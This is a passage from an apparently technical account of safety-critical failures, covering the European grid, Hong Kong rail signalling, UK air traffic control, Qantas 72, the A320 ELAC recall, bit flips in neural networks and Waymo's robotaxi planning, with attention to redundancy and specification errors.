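*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)² = 0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051,

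where *p* is the probability that one computer is out and *β* is the share of failures with a common cause. Both computers are now out in about 51 hours out of a million, and common causes account for 50 of them. A third identical computer would almost eliminate the remaining hour but leave the 50 untouched.

The dip counters in South Australia's wind turbines led to a common-cause failure of this kind in 2016. When two computers share a software mistake, *β* is effectively 1, because any input that triggers the mistake in one will trigger it in the other, however far apart they are.

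### Continental Europe, January 2019: one measurement counted twice

The grids of mainland Europe, from Portugal to Turkey, share one frequency, and each grid operator has to keep its own area in balance. A load frequency controller does this automatically. It calculates the area control error,

(measured exports − scheduled exports) + *K* × (frequency − 50),

where *K*, in megawatts per hertz, allows for the way the area's own power stations respond to a change in frequency. If the result is positive, the area is producing too much and the controller orders power stations to reduce their output. If it is negative, the controller orders more.

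At 1:25 pm on 9 January 2019, a telecommunication line failed between the substations of St. Peter in Austria and Simbach in Germany. It had been carrying flow measurements for four cross-border power lines to the German grid operator TenneT, according to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019). The equipment sent a new value only when the flow changed, so the absence of new values could mean a steady flow or a broken connection. TenneT's controller kept using the last values it had received, which added up to exports of 723 megawatts.

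German wind farms were producing 34 gigawatts when the line failed. Over the next day and a half, their output fell as low as 4 gigawatts and the flow on the four lines reversed, with Germany importing up to 330 megawatts. The controller still counted 723 megawatts of exports, so its error reached 1,053 megawatts (723 + 330).

Say that TenneT's area was due to export 2,000 megawatts in total and was doing so. With an error of 1,000, the measured exports came to 3,000, so the controller ordered power stations to produce 1,000 megawatts less. The measured exports then matched the schedule and the area control error returned to zero, while the area was really 1,000 megawatts short. On the European grid, a shortage of about 27,000 megawatts lowers the frequency by one hertz, so this one would lower it by

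1,000 ÷ 27,000 ≈ 0.037 hertz.

ENTSO-E attributed a drop of up to 0.06 hertz to the error, which is more than this conversion gives.

TenneT's equipment split a single measurement of each line into two values and sent both to the controller. TenneT thought one value could replace the other if a measurement was lost, but both depended on the same measurement. *Towards Safety and Security Testing of Cyberphysical Power Systems by Shape Validation* (Geiger, Hacker and colleagues, 2025) describes three supposedly redundant channels, two of which ran through the same substation. ENTSO-E's diagram marks the same weak point for a metering value, so the third channel may not have been fully independent either.

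The duplicate value also delayed the repair, because it appeared to confirm the first. Staff at Amprion, the German operator that monitors frequency for the northern half of the grid, noticed the problem at about 10 am on 10 January. They and their Swiss counterparts added up the area control errors for the whole grid. The total was positive, which should have meant a high frequency, so they concluded that at least one operator was using wrong input data.

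At 5 pm TenneT checked its controller's inputs and found that the first and second values agreed. At 11 pm it telephoned its neighbours to compare the flows on every cross-border line. The flows agreed too, because its staff were reading from other instruments that still worked. The staff did not compare those instruments with the controller's values until the next morning. They corrected the error at 9:37 am, 44 hours after the line had failed.

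### The drop to 49.808 hertz

By then the error had combined with an older problem in the electricity market. Traders buy and sell electricity in fixed blocks of up to an hour, and power stations change their output abruptly between blocks. But demand changes smoothly, so supply and demand briefly diverge around the hour. In February 2018 this effect alone had lowered the frequency to 0.168 hertz below normal.

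At 9:02 pm on 10 January 2019, the frequency fell to 49.808 hertz, which was 0.192 below normal and the largest deviation since 2006. The false measurement accounted for about 0.06 hertz of the drop, and the change of schedules at 9 pm accounted for most of the rest. The French grid operator's equipment then automatically disconnected large industrial customers whose contracts allow it. French demand fell by 1,250 megawatts within five seconds and by about 1,700 within 30 seconds, and the frequency recovered.

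The full investigation found that almost all of Europe's reserves that respond automatically to frequency were in use at 9:02 pm. These reserves total about 3,000 megawatts, enough to cover the loss of two large power plants. If another large disturbance had followed, operators would have had to disconnect more industrial customers or begin load shedding. ENTSO-E's announcement of its findings, *Technical report on the January 2019 significant frequency deviations in Continental Europe* (2019), described the power supply as "never endangered".

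Geiger and colleagues call the shared channel a misconfiguration, which is right if TenneT's requirements called for independent channels and its staff connected them wrongly. ENTSO-E recommended checking both how operators define fail-safe measurement and how they implement it, so it did not settle which was at fault. The missing check for frozen values looks more like a specification error. TenneT's alarms were not suited to this kind of fault, and the European procedure for detecting lasting deviations had no criterion for those below 0.05 hertz.

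An engineer could have found the shared channel on a diagram of the data flow. Geiger and colleagues propose a program to find such channels automatically. Operators would list every station that forwards each measurement, and the program would flag measurements that should be independent but pass through the same station. The researchers demonstrated the program on a simplified model of the 2019 event.

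However, the rule they print is looser than the one they describe. It treats two measurements as independent if each passes through at least one station that the other does not. A program with this rule would contain a specification error, because two copies of a measurement could come down the same broken line and still count as independent if separate devices handled them afterwards.

Grid operators have since agreed measures to prevent and detect such lasting deviations, according to ENTSO-E's *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations*. The deviations still caused continental Europe to miss its frequency quality target in 2023, according to NESO, Great Britain's electricity system operator. Frozen measurements may have contributed little to this, since wrong schedules and deliberate imbalances also cause lasting deviations.

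### Hong Kong, 18 March 2019: the third computer

Hong Kong's rail operator, MTR, was replacing the signalling on seven lines. In the new system, trains send their position and speed by radio to a zone controller, a computer that manages one stretch of line and sends each train a limit on how far it may go. The zone controller also stores data on conflict zones, such as junctions and crossovers, which only one train may enter at a time.

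Signalling systems usually have two such computers for each stretch. MTR's had three, according to the *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019) by Hong Kong's railway safety regulator, the Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD). The secondary computer was a hot standby, which stayed synchronised with the primary and could take over at once. The third was a warm standby, which received only some of the active computer's data every 100 milliseconds.

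The contractor left out the rest to prevent a common-cause failure. If bad data stopped the primary computer, it would probably stop the secondary as well, and a third computer with the same data would stop too. The third computer therefore did not receive six kinds of route data, including the conflict zones. After taking control, it had to rebuild them from permanent records in its own database and current information from trackside equipment.

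That was a reasonable defence against bad data, but the trains' safety now depended on a rebuilding routine that ran only after two other computers had failed. In July 2017 the contractor, a joint venture of Alstom and Thales, changed the software and introduced an error that stopped the routine from running for conflict zones.

In the early hours of 18 March 2019, with the line closed to passengers, MTR held a drill with 34 trains. The drill simulated a rush-hour failure of the primary and secondary computers for the stretch that includes Central station. The third computer took over without any data for the conflict zone at Central's crossover, so it let two trains enter the zone. A train arriving at 19 km/h struck one leaving at 31 km/h. The driver of the arriving train pressed the emergency stop button too late. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day. No trains ran between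 Central and Admiralty for two days, Tsang reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

Only the third computer had the error. The other two kept their conflict-zone data and would have held one of the trains back. Adding the third computer as an extra standby had avoided one common-cause failure but introduced this new fault. Requiring trains to stop until the computer had rebuilt every conflict zone in its database would probably have prevented the collision.

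### What the Hong Kong tests left out

EMSD called the cause a programming error, but the design documents were also incomplete. They listed three kinds of data that would not be copied to the third computer (route requests, route authorisations and the limits of each train's movement) but did not mention conflict zones. Nobody had properly recorded how the computer should rebuild the conflict-zone data, so later reviewers had no written requirement to check the code against, and the coding error survived.

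The contractor had not fully simulated conflicting routes after a double failure, either at the factory or on the line. An international standard for this type of signalling recommends simulating as much as possible before equipment leaves the factory. After the crash, investigators ran the same version of the software on simulators in Hong Kong and Toronto, and the simulated trains collided in the same way. This is strong evidence that a suitable test would have exposed the error before any real train was at risk.

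Roderick Smith, a professor at Imperial College who advised EMSD, was more sympathetic to the testers. He thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn everything complex software might do by testing it away from the railway. That is true in general, but this scenario was easy to foresee, because the third computer existed only to take over after a double failure and keeping trains apart at crossovers is one of a zone controller's basic tasks.

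MTR had also received warnings from an independent safety assessor it had hired. In October 2018 he reported that weaknesses in the contractor's safety assurance could lead to an accident. In February and March 2019 he added that he did not believe the system fully met international standards, and that the chance of an unsafe event was unacceptably high. MTR postponed the opening by six months but continued the drills. The assessor's job was to certify the system for passengers, so nobody had asked him whether it was ready for tests with moving trains. TPD System Asia, a consultancy that EMSD hired, found that poor communication had led people to misread a PowerPoint presentation as permission for the drills.

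It is less clear whether heeding the assessor would have exposed the error. The contractor had planned an independent audit of the software for February but did not finish it on time. EMSD thought the audit might have found the error, while its consultants thought the audit could still have missed it. A new version of the software was due in May, but the planned changes did not include a fix for this error because nobody knew about it. Pausing the drills would have delayed the collision but might not have prevented it.

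EMSD's advisers also questioned the third computer itself. According to Felix Schmid, a railway signalling specialist at the University of Birmingham, MTR had specifically asked for it in order to meet strict targets for availability, the share of time that the system is working. TPD System Asia found no clear need for it or benefit from it, and thought that adding it had weakened the advantage of using proven core software. With only two computers, a failure of both would presumably have stopped the trains, inconveniencing passengers but keeping them safe.

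Tsang reported that MTR's own panel blamed Thales for three errors in the software work. EMSD accepted the panel's account of the cause but said MTR should not rely too heavily on its contractor, especially for a non-standard design. MTR agreed to widen the assessor's role to cover tests with trains, to improve its simulator, and to consider introducing the standby computers in stages or replacing them with another arrangement.

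### United Kingdom, 28 August 2023: one flight plan, two shutdowns

In the UK failure, every computer, cable and power supply was working. NATS, the company that provides most of the country's air traffic control, uses a processor called FPRSA-R to prepare flight plans for its controllers. An airline files a plan listing some of the waypoints (named positions on the map) along the route. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, adds more waypoints and sends the expanded plan to the countries concerned. FPRSA-R must then find the part of the route in UK airspace.

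On the morning of 28 August, a public holiday, the processor received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) reports that the processor searched the waypoints in the expanded plan for an exit point, but accepted one only if the same name also appeared in the plan the airline had filed.

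| Search | Waypoint tried | Name in the filed plan? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to UK airspace | APSOV | – | Accepted |
| Exit | SITET | No, added by Eurocontrol | Rejected |
| Exit | ETRAT | No | Rejected |
| Exit | DVL, meaning Deauville in France | Yes, but meaning Devil's Lake in North Dakota | Accepted |

Devil's Lake comes long before the Atlantic crossing, so the processor calculated that the aircraft left UK airspace before entering it. Because this route was impossible, the software raised a critical exception, an error that stops the whole program. The processor disconnected itself to avoid sending false data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan, made the same calculation and disconnected too. All of this took about 20 seconds.

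Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand. They could manage about 60 an hour, whereas the processor handled about 800 in a busy hour.

More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a name with another. The failure required two waypoints with the same name, one before UK airspace and the other just after it. The first had to be in the filed plan and the second only in Eurocontrol's expanded version, and the filed plan had to omit the true exit point. NATS counted six such attributes and said the plan would have gone through normally if any one had been absent.

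The processor had handled more than 15 million plans since September 2018 without receiving this combination. iTnews' *Duplicate waypoint name caused UK air traffic outage* called it a "one in 15 million chance". Fifteen million plans in almost five years is about 3 million a year, so an event with those odds would happen about once every five years. A single failure is too little evidence for a precise estimate, but the risk was not remote for a national system.

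### Two mistakes behind the UK shutdown

NATS had foreseen duplicate names, and its design document required the processor to handle them. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, acknowledged that its programmers had missed this part of the logic because the code was more complicated than they had expected. The missing code would have ignored a duplicate that came before UK airspace. The mistake was therefore a coding error, and both computers contained it because they ran identical software.

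The response to the impossible route was different, because both processors did what their designers intended. Handing the work to a backup makes sense if the primary has a hardware fault. If a corrupted memory bit had caused the exception, the backup's memory would have been sound and it would have processed the plan correctly. Both companies told the panel that the backup was mainly meant to cover failures of hardware and of connections to other systems. But when the plan itself causes the exception, the same rule sends that plan to the only other machine that can do the work.

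NATS defended the shutdown, arguing that the software could not determine whether the problem was confined to one plan and that continuing might have given controllers wrong data. That argument justifies stopping the first processor but is weaker for the second, because a plan that has just shut down one working computer is the most likely cause when another shuts down while processing it. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented the backup from receiving a plan that had already stopped the primary. In its preliminary report, quoted by Computer Weekly, NATS had also accepted that removing the plan would have been better.

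The designers chose not to set plans aside because later messages amend earlier ones, so a missing plan can corrupt the updates that follow. In effect, they put complete data ahead of keeping the service running. Stopping the service over a single plan was disproportionate, since staff already corrected a small number of rejected plans by hand every day.

### Why the repair took six hours

The effort to make sure no plan was lost also blocked the repair. A separate message switch passes plans to the processor and keeps each one at the front of its queue until the processor confirms that it has handled the plan. The processor shut down before it could confirm this one, so each time engineers reconnected the two machines, the switch resent the plan and the processor shut down again. The engineers had put new plans in a separate holding queue, but did not realise that the original plan was still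 in the switch's queue.

The engineer who could carry out a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to reach the site. The restart did not help because the flight plan was still waiting to be processed. NATS contacted Frequentis Comsoft only after more than four hours, and the manufacturer, by its own estimate, found the answer within 30 minutes. Automatic processing had stopped at 8:32 am and resumed at 2:32 pm.

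Controllers had four hours of stored flight data, but it became less accurate as aircraft changed their speed, height or route. From 11 am NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour. It reduced the limit to 60 at 12:20 and to 30 at 1 pm, and lifted the last restrictions at about 6 pm. NATS reported no safety incidents.

The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority. Aviation News' *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report* breaks this down into about 300,000 people with cancelled flights, 95,000 with delays of more than three hours and 300,000 with shorter delays. The panel put the cost to airlines at about £65 million, based on figures from those most affected, and the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. Earlier press reports had put the airlines' costs alone above £100 million.

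### The review's findings on testing and backups

NATS filtered out such plans immediately and installed corrected software three weeks later. In its own investigation, NATS recommended only that it keep applying its existing test methods well, because nobody can test every combination of circumstances. The panel disagreed and recommended a review of NATS's software assurance. It would have expected the manufacturer to test the code against the requirement and NATS to check the result before accepting the software.

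The panel's argument is stronger, because NATS did not need to predict the flight from Los Angeles. NATS had already written a requirement about duplicate names, and a tester could have made up a short route to check it. A carelessly chosen route might still have missed the error, since most plans with duplicate names went through normally.

The panel also recommended that NATS keep as much airspace open as possible during a failure, and match the number of skilled engineers on site to the amount of air traffic. NATS had estimated that keeping them on site at all times would cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The panel accepted that this might be too much but thought having them there in busier periods could be worth the money.

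In its fourth recommendation, the panel asked NATS to review its policy on backup software and explain which systems have different software in their main and backup versions and which do not. The two flight-plan processors had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but ran the same software on the same type of hardware. NATS uses different software in the main and backup versions of its most critical systems, such as radar and radio. It said that doing this for flight plans would cost too much, and neither it nor the manufacturer knew of another air traffic organisation that did so.

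A second program would have had a fair chance of preventing this failure. NATS's requirement was correct, so another team might have implemented the part the first team missed, although experiments have found that independently written versions can fail on the same inputs. If the requirement had been wrong, both teams would probably have built the same mistake into their programs.

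## Aircraft control computers and AI chips: corrupted values that the software did not reject

The UK flight-plan processors shut down because they had calculated an impossible route, but a control computer can also accept a false number and keep running. In October 2008 the flight computers of a Qantas airliner pushed its nose down in response to false readings from one faulty unit, while two other units supplied correct ones. In late 2025 airlines had to modify control computers across thousands of Airbus A320-family aircraft after the manufacturer concluded that radiation could corrupt their data. Both cases involved conventional software, but learned components also run on chips whose data can be corrupted. One altered bit can ruin a learned component's output or have no effect on it.

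### How a number can change while the computer keeps running

A computer stores numbers as bits, each 0 or 1. In an eight-bit whole number, the leftmost bit is worth 128 and the rightmost is worth 1, so 00000011 means 3. Flipping the rightmost bit changes the 3 to 2, and flipping the leftmost bit changes it to 131. Both are valid numbers, so the program continues with either.

A high-energy particle from the sun or deep space can flip a bit when it strikes a chip. Engineers call this a single event upset. The cell that held the bit is usually undamaged and works normally the next time the computer writes to it. Some memory holds extra check bits that let it repair a single flipped bit, but these do not protect a number while the processor is working on it.

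A value can also be wrong before it reaches the computer. For example, a loose connection or a fault in the electronics that send the reading can cause a sensor spike, a false reading that lasts a fraction of a second. Unlike the frozen measurements in Germany in 2019, a spike disappears before anyone can check it.

A manufacturing defect or wear can also make a processor miscalculate without raising an error. The fault remains after a restart and may affect only a few operations on particular numbers. Repeating the calculation on the same processor may give the same wrong answer, but running it on a sound processor would expose the error.

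### How the Qantas computers filtered their readings

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was carrying 315 people from Singapore to Perth in an Airbus A330. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed the accident in *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011).

The false readings that mattered were of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. The A330's flight computers automatically lower the nose when the angle passes a threshold, and the pilots cannot override them while this protection is active. The threshold is a priority value because it determines when preventing a stall takes precedence over the pilots' commands.

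Three units each supplied a reading from a separate sensor. For most measurements, the flight computers used the median of the three, which excludes a single extreme value. For angle of attack, they used the average of readings 1 and 2 and limited how fast it could change. The designers avoided the median here because sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same way, and the median would then be one of their wrong readings.

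The computers also compared all three readings 25 times a second. If a reading stayed too far from the median for more than 1 second, they rejected the unit that supplied it for the rest of the flight. As soon as reading 1 or 2 was too far from the median, they stopped using both and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. Then they took a new average of readings 1 and 2 and used it once without comparing it with reading 3 or limiting the change.

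This filter handled a single short spike, because the reading was normal again when the 1.2 seconds ended. It also handled a reading that jumped and stayed wrong, because the computers rejected the unit after 1 second and used reading 3 in its place. But if one spike ended within a second and another was present at 1.2 seconds, the second passed straight through. Airbus's simulations reproduced the first dive with these values:

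| Time since the first spike began | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 to 1.2 seconds | Spikes, then returns to normal | 2.3° | 2.3°, held from before |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6°, second spike | 2.3° | About 26° |
| After the second spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falls gradually to 2.3° |

The value of 26° is the average of 50.6° and 2.3°. The usual method, taking the median of 50.6°, 2.3° and 2.3°, would have given 2.3° and ignored the spike.

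In the simulation, the second spike lasted about 0.4 seconds past the end of the holding period, but the false value kept the nose-down command active for about 1.8 seconds. The limit on rapid changes, which normally kept out sudden errors, slowed the return to the correct value.

A larger spike might have done less harm, because the computers would have switched to a mode without the main stall protection if the average of readings 1 and 2 had exceeded 30°. That protection supplied 4° of the 10° of elevator movement in the first dive. (The elevators are the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose.) With reading 2 at 2.3°, reading 1 would have had to exceed 57.7° to cause the switch.

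### Two dives in three minutes

Unit 1 began producing spikes at 12:40 pm local time, with the aircraft at 37,000 feet. The autopilot disconnected within two seconds and the captain flew by hand. Warnings sounded for a stall and excessive speed, although the standby instruments showed neither. No message the crew received at that stage indicated a problem with the flight controls.

At 12:42:27 the nose dropped to 8.4° below level. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet before he returned it to its assigned height. In a second dive at 12:45:08, the nose reached 3.5° below level and the aircraft lost 400 feet.

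The first dive threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened. At least 110 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously, and another 39 people received hospital treatment. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

The A330 has three primary flight computers, each with one channel that gives commands and another that monitors them. This duplication could not prevent the dive because every channel applied the same rule to the same false reading. But the channels sampled the readings at slightly different moments, so their results briefly disagreed and the monitoring channels reported faults. After the second dive, these faults put the aircraft into the mode without the main stall protection, so a third dive as severe as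 the first was unlikely.

### Why Airbus had not tested for paired spikes

Airbus introduced the 1.2-second rule when it redesigned the original filter, which came from the smaller A320, to correct another problem. In December 1991, on a test flight of the A340, which shares the A330's control system, sensors 2 and 3 were briefly wrong together, and the computers rejected the correct unit. Airbus judged that the aircraft could use a remembered value for at most 1.2 seconds in rapid manoeuvres, so the new filter used that limit and required a fresh value at the end.

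In its safety assessment, Airbus had already identified the risk of a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract, and classed it as "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic". The only cause it identified was two units giving false readings at the same time. Airbus also considered a single unit whose readings drifted or spiked, and concluded that the filter could handle such readings.

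Airbus knew that spikes occurred, but in its experience they were very few on any one flight. The manufacturer of the units had not listed repeated spikes among the ways the units could fail. Engineers could enter false readings in Airbus's simulator, but they could not try every sequence, so they chose tests for the faults they had identified. They recreated the situation from the test flight and reran their earlier tests, none of which included two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. European regulators told the ATSB that a certifying authority would not normally examine a change like this one closely.

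The investigators thought that a systematic check would probably have revealed the flaw. Engineers would have had to try every type of input in each mode of the filter, especially as it switched between modes. Testing a whole flight control system this way would be a huge task, but this filter was a small part with only a few modes.

The mistake was a specification error, because the computers did what the filter's design required. The ATSB agreed that the requirements looked incomplete, but doubted that calling them incomplete was useful, because the designers would probably have written a rule about repeated spikes only if they had already known of the danger. The ATSB therefore placed more weight on the safety assessment and other checks of the design.

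Regulators allowed a hazardous failure at most once in 10 million flight hours. A330s and A340s had flown more than 28 million hours with one such dive, so the record met that limit. Airbus had set itself a stricter target of less than once in a billion hours, at which rate 28 million hours would produce at most

28,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.028 dives.

The calculation had omitted a way for the dive to happen, whatever the true rate was. Airbus later redesigned the filter. The A320 and A380 did not need the change because their filters had no holding period.

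### What caused the spikes

In many of the spikes, the processor in unit 1 attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, so the flight computers received a number labelled as an angle of attack that represented something else. The unit's range check could not catch these errors because it ran before the mislabelling, and most of the false values were within the permitted range anyway.

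The ATSB found too little evidence to determine what started this. It judged a software bug, a lasting hardware fault, vibration, temperature and radio interference to be unlikely causes. A particle strike remained possible, and the affected units lacked the error-correcting memory that the manufacturer fitted from about 2002. But the same unit had failed in the same way in September 2006, and a similar unit did so in December 2008. The ATSB thought it very unlikely that random strikes would produce the same effect twice in one unit without affecting many others, unless that unit was unusually sensitive.

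In the 2006 failure, the flight computers also received spikes, and false stall warnings continued for about 30 minutes, but nobody reported any effect on the aircraft's path. The fault and the flawed filter were present on that flight, but the spikes evidently did not arrive at the times needed to cause a dive.

### The A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather. It lost about 100 feet, and four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to the NTSB text reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The crew diverted to Tampa.

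The nose stayed down for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to the French investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*. According to the notice, this probably happened while control was passing between two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. JetBlue identified the second ELAC as the cause from flight recorder data and replaced it, according to the airline's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

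On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". In a message to operators quoted by AirInsight, Airbus traced the weakness to one model of the computer, ELAC B, running software version L104. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive the same day, requiring affected aircraft to have ELACs with version L103+ before their next flight with passengers.

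The order affected about 6,000 aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). That was roughly half of the A320-family fleet. The Greek news site Reporter.gr said that about two-thirds of the affected aircraft would need around two hours of work to restore the earlier software, while hundreds of others might need new hardware. In *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident* (2025), Kammel and Philip wrote that about 1,000 older aircraft could not have the quick update. Airbus later said that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed modification, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

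### What investigators had established by 2026

The loss of height, the injuries and the replacement of the computer are well documented. The radiation explanation comes from Airbus. The NTSB was more cautious in January 2026, writing that Airbus's preliminary assessment had identified "a concern with ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor", without mentioning radiation. Investigators had examined the ELACs at the French factory of their manufacturer, Thales, and sent other components to their manufacturers for testing. The NTSB gave no results and said its investigation was ongoing.

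EASA replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) on 8 July. The new directive also calls a malfunction of the ELAC a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. It warns that in the worst case the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines may now fit other approved ELACs as well as those with L103+, but L104 remains banned.

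A working paper for a regional meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) calls the malfunction a contributing factor, without the word "possible". It gives the "specific root cause" as a weakness in the ELAC's combination of software and hardware when exposed to solar flares and cosmic radiation. This explanation comes from Airbus's message to operators, so the paper does not independently confirm it.

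Older software could protect the same computer against radiation if newer software is more exposed to flipped bits. In an online discussion among safety engineers, *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, one participant pointed out that a condition in new software could in theory have this effect. In an invented example, one version recalculates a limit 50 times a second, while the next calculates it once before take-off and stores it. A flipped bit would affect the first version for a fiftieth of a second and the second for the rest of the flight, so the software change could turn a harmless upset into a dangerous one.

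If Airbus is right, the flipped bit was a hardware fault and L104 failed to contain it. Whether that failure was a specification error depends on what the requirements said about corrupted data. According to Reporter.gr, Thales said the computer met Airbus's specification and the software concerned was not Thales's responsibility. That would point to an error in the requirements or in another supplier's software, but Thales has an obvious interest in avoiding blame.

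The evidence supports the recall better than it supports the claim that radiation caused the JetBlue dive. Airbus could find a weakness in L104 by analysing the design, even if something else had caused the dive. To show that radiation caused it, investigators would need evidence that a bit flipped in that computer on that day. Dewi Daniels treats the radiation link as a suspicion in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026), an article for the Safety-Critical Systems Club.

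### Flipped bits in a neural network

A neural network, the most common kind of learned component, multiplies and adds numbers in a long series of steps. Its weights are the numbers that training produced, and its activations are the intermediate results for a particular input, such as a camera image. A flipped bit in a stored weight affects every later input until the computer reloads the weights, while one in an activation usually affects only the current input.

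The harm depends heavily on which bit flips. A common 32-bit format has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and 23 for a fraction. Apart from a few special cases, the value is

±(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127).

A weight of 0.5 has a fraction of 0 and an exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the leftmost exponent bit changes the exponent to 254 and the weight to 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the last bit of the fraction raises the weight by only 0.00000006.

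Suppose that a tiny network in a car has two inputs, 0.8 and 0.5, and chooses whichever label has the higher score:

pedestrian = (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02

empty road = (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.50

The correct answer is "pedestrian". The table shows how a flipped bit in the weight of 0.5 would change the second score.

| Flipped bit | New weight | Score for empty road | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
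| None | 0.5 | 0.50 | Pedestrian |
| Last fraction bit | 0.50000006 | 0.50 | Pedestrian |
| First fraction bit | 0.75 | 0.70 | Pedestrian |
| Sign | −0.5 | −0.30 | Pedestrian |
| Last exponent bit | 1 | 0.90 | Pedestrian |
| First exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^38 | 1.4 × 10^38 | Empty road |

Flipping any of the other six exponent bits only makes the weight smaller, so just one of the 32 possible flips changes the answer. That flip would make the network report an empty road whenever the first input was above zero, except for extremely small values. The same flip in the pedestrian weight of 0.9 would make it report a pedestrian instead. The car would then keep stopping for no reason, which people would notice much sooner.

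The number format also affects the risk. Many AI chips use a 16-bit format that keeps all eight exponent bits and shortens the fraction, so a random flip in a weight has a one in 16 chance of hitting the most dangerous bit, instead of one in 32. Whole-number formats limit the damage. If the network stored its weights in steps of 0.01 as signed eight-bit whole numbers, which run from −128 to 127, the weight of 0.5 would be stored as 50. The leftmost bit marks negative numbers, so flipping it would lower the weight. The worst upward flip would add 64 and make the weight 1.14. The score for an empty road would then be 1.012, just below the pedestrian's 1.02. If the original scores had been slightly closer, this flip would have changed the answer.

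Researchers use fault injection to measure how bit flips affect a neural network. They record the network's answers on a set of test inputs, flip a bit, run the same inputs again and count the answers that change. The result depends on how they choose the bits. Suppose a network has 10 million 32-bit weights and only the first exponent bit of each weight can do harm. About 97% of random flips would then be harmless, but 10 million different bits could each cause a failure. This percentage does not apply directly to real networks, because their many layers can absorb an error or spread it.

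No published accident investigation appears to have traced a crash or a blackout to a flipped bit in a neural network. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because restarting the computer reloads the weights and removes the error. The faulty Qantas unit worked normally after a restart, and the ATSB could not find the trigger even though it had the unit to test. Investigators would need a copy of the memory from before the restart to identify a flipped weight, or a recording of inputs and outputs that the undamaged network could not reproduce.

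## Waymo, 2024 to 2026: damage scores, hazard priorities and dark traffic signals

On 21 May 2024 a driverless taxi owned by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, partly because its software had given the pole a "low damage score". Waymo has since recalled its taxis for driving off while a school bus was still stopped, failing to stop at flood water and entering closed freeway lanes. In December 2025 its taxis blocked junctions in San Francisco after a power cut darkened the traffic signals.

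Robotaxis rely heavily on learned components, but some of Waymo's failures resemble wrong priorities in conventional software, because the car detected a hazard and then prioritized another goal. Much of the evidence comes from Waymo's recall filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. These recalls rarely take cars off the road, because Waymo owns the whole fleet and usually fixes it by sending out new software or maps.

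### How a robotaxi chooses a path

A robotaxi's perception software estimates the type, size, position and speed of each object around the car. Prediction software estimates what the moving objects will do over the next few seconds, such as whether a waiting bus is about to pull out. A planner then compares several paths the car could take and sends the best one to the steering and brakes. The car repeats this many times a second, using a detailed map the company prepared in advance.

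Waymo's recall filings do not explain how its planner compares paths. A simple planner might give each path a cost of

(probability of contact × damage score) + cost of any detour,

and choose the cheapest. The damage score rates how much harm a collision with the object would do. Suppose a car is pulling over and an object lies directly ahead, so contact is certain unless the car goes around it, at a cost of 10. With invented scores, the planner would choose as follows:

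| Object ahead | Damage score | Cost of driving straight on | Cost of going around | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty plastic bag | 1 | 1 | 10 | Straight on |
| Utility pole, scored correctly | 500 | 500 | 10 | Around |
| Utility pole, scored too low | 40 | 40 | 10 | Around |
| Utility pole, scored far too low | 4 | 4 | 10 | Straight on |

The planner needs low scores for some objects, because a car that braked sharply for every plastic bag might be hit from behind. The scores don't have to be accurate, as long as they fall on the right side of 10. A pole with a score of 40 is badly underrated, but the car still avoids it, so engineers who only watch how the car drives would not notice the error.

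A Waymo car automatically requests advice from a remote team when its software is uncertain how to proceed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The staff signal the safest action to the car without taking control of it, and the car typically then continues.

### The pole in Phoenix, May 2024

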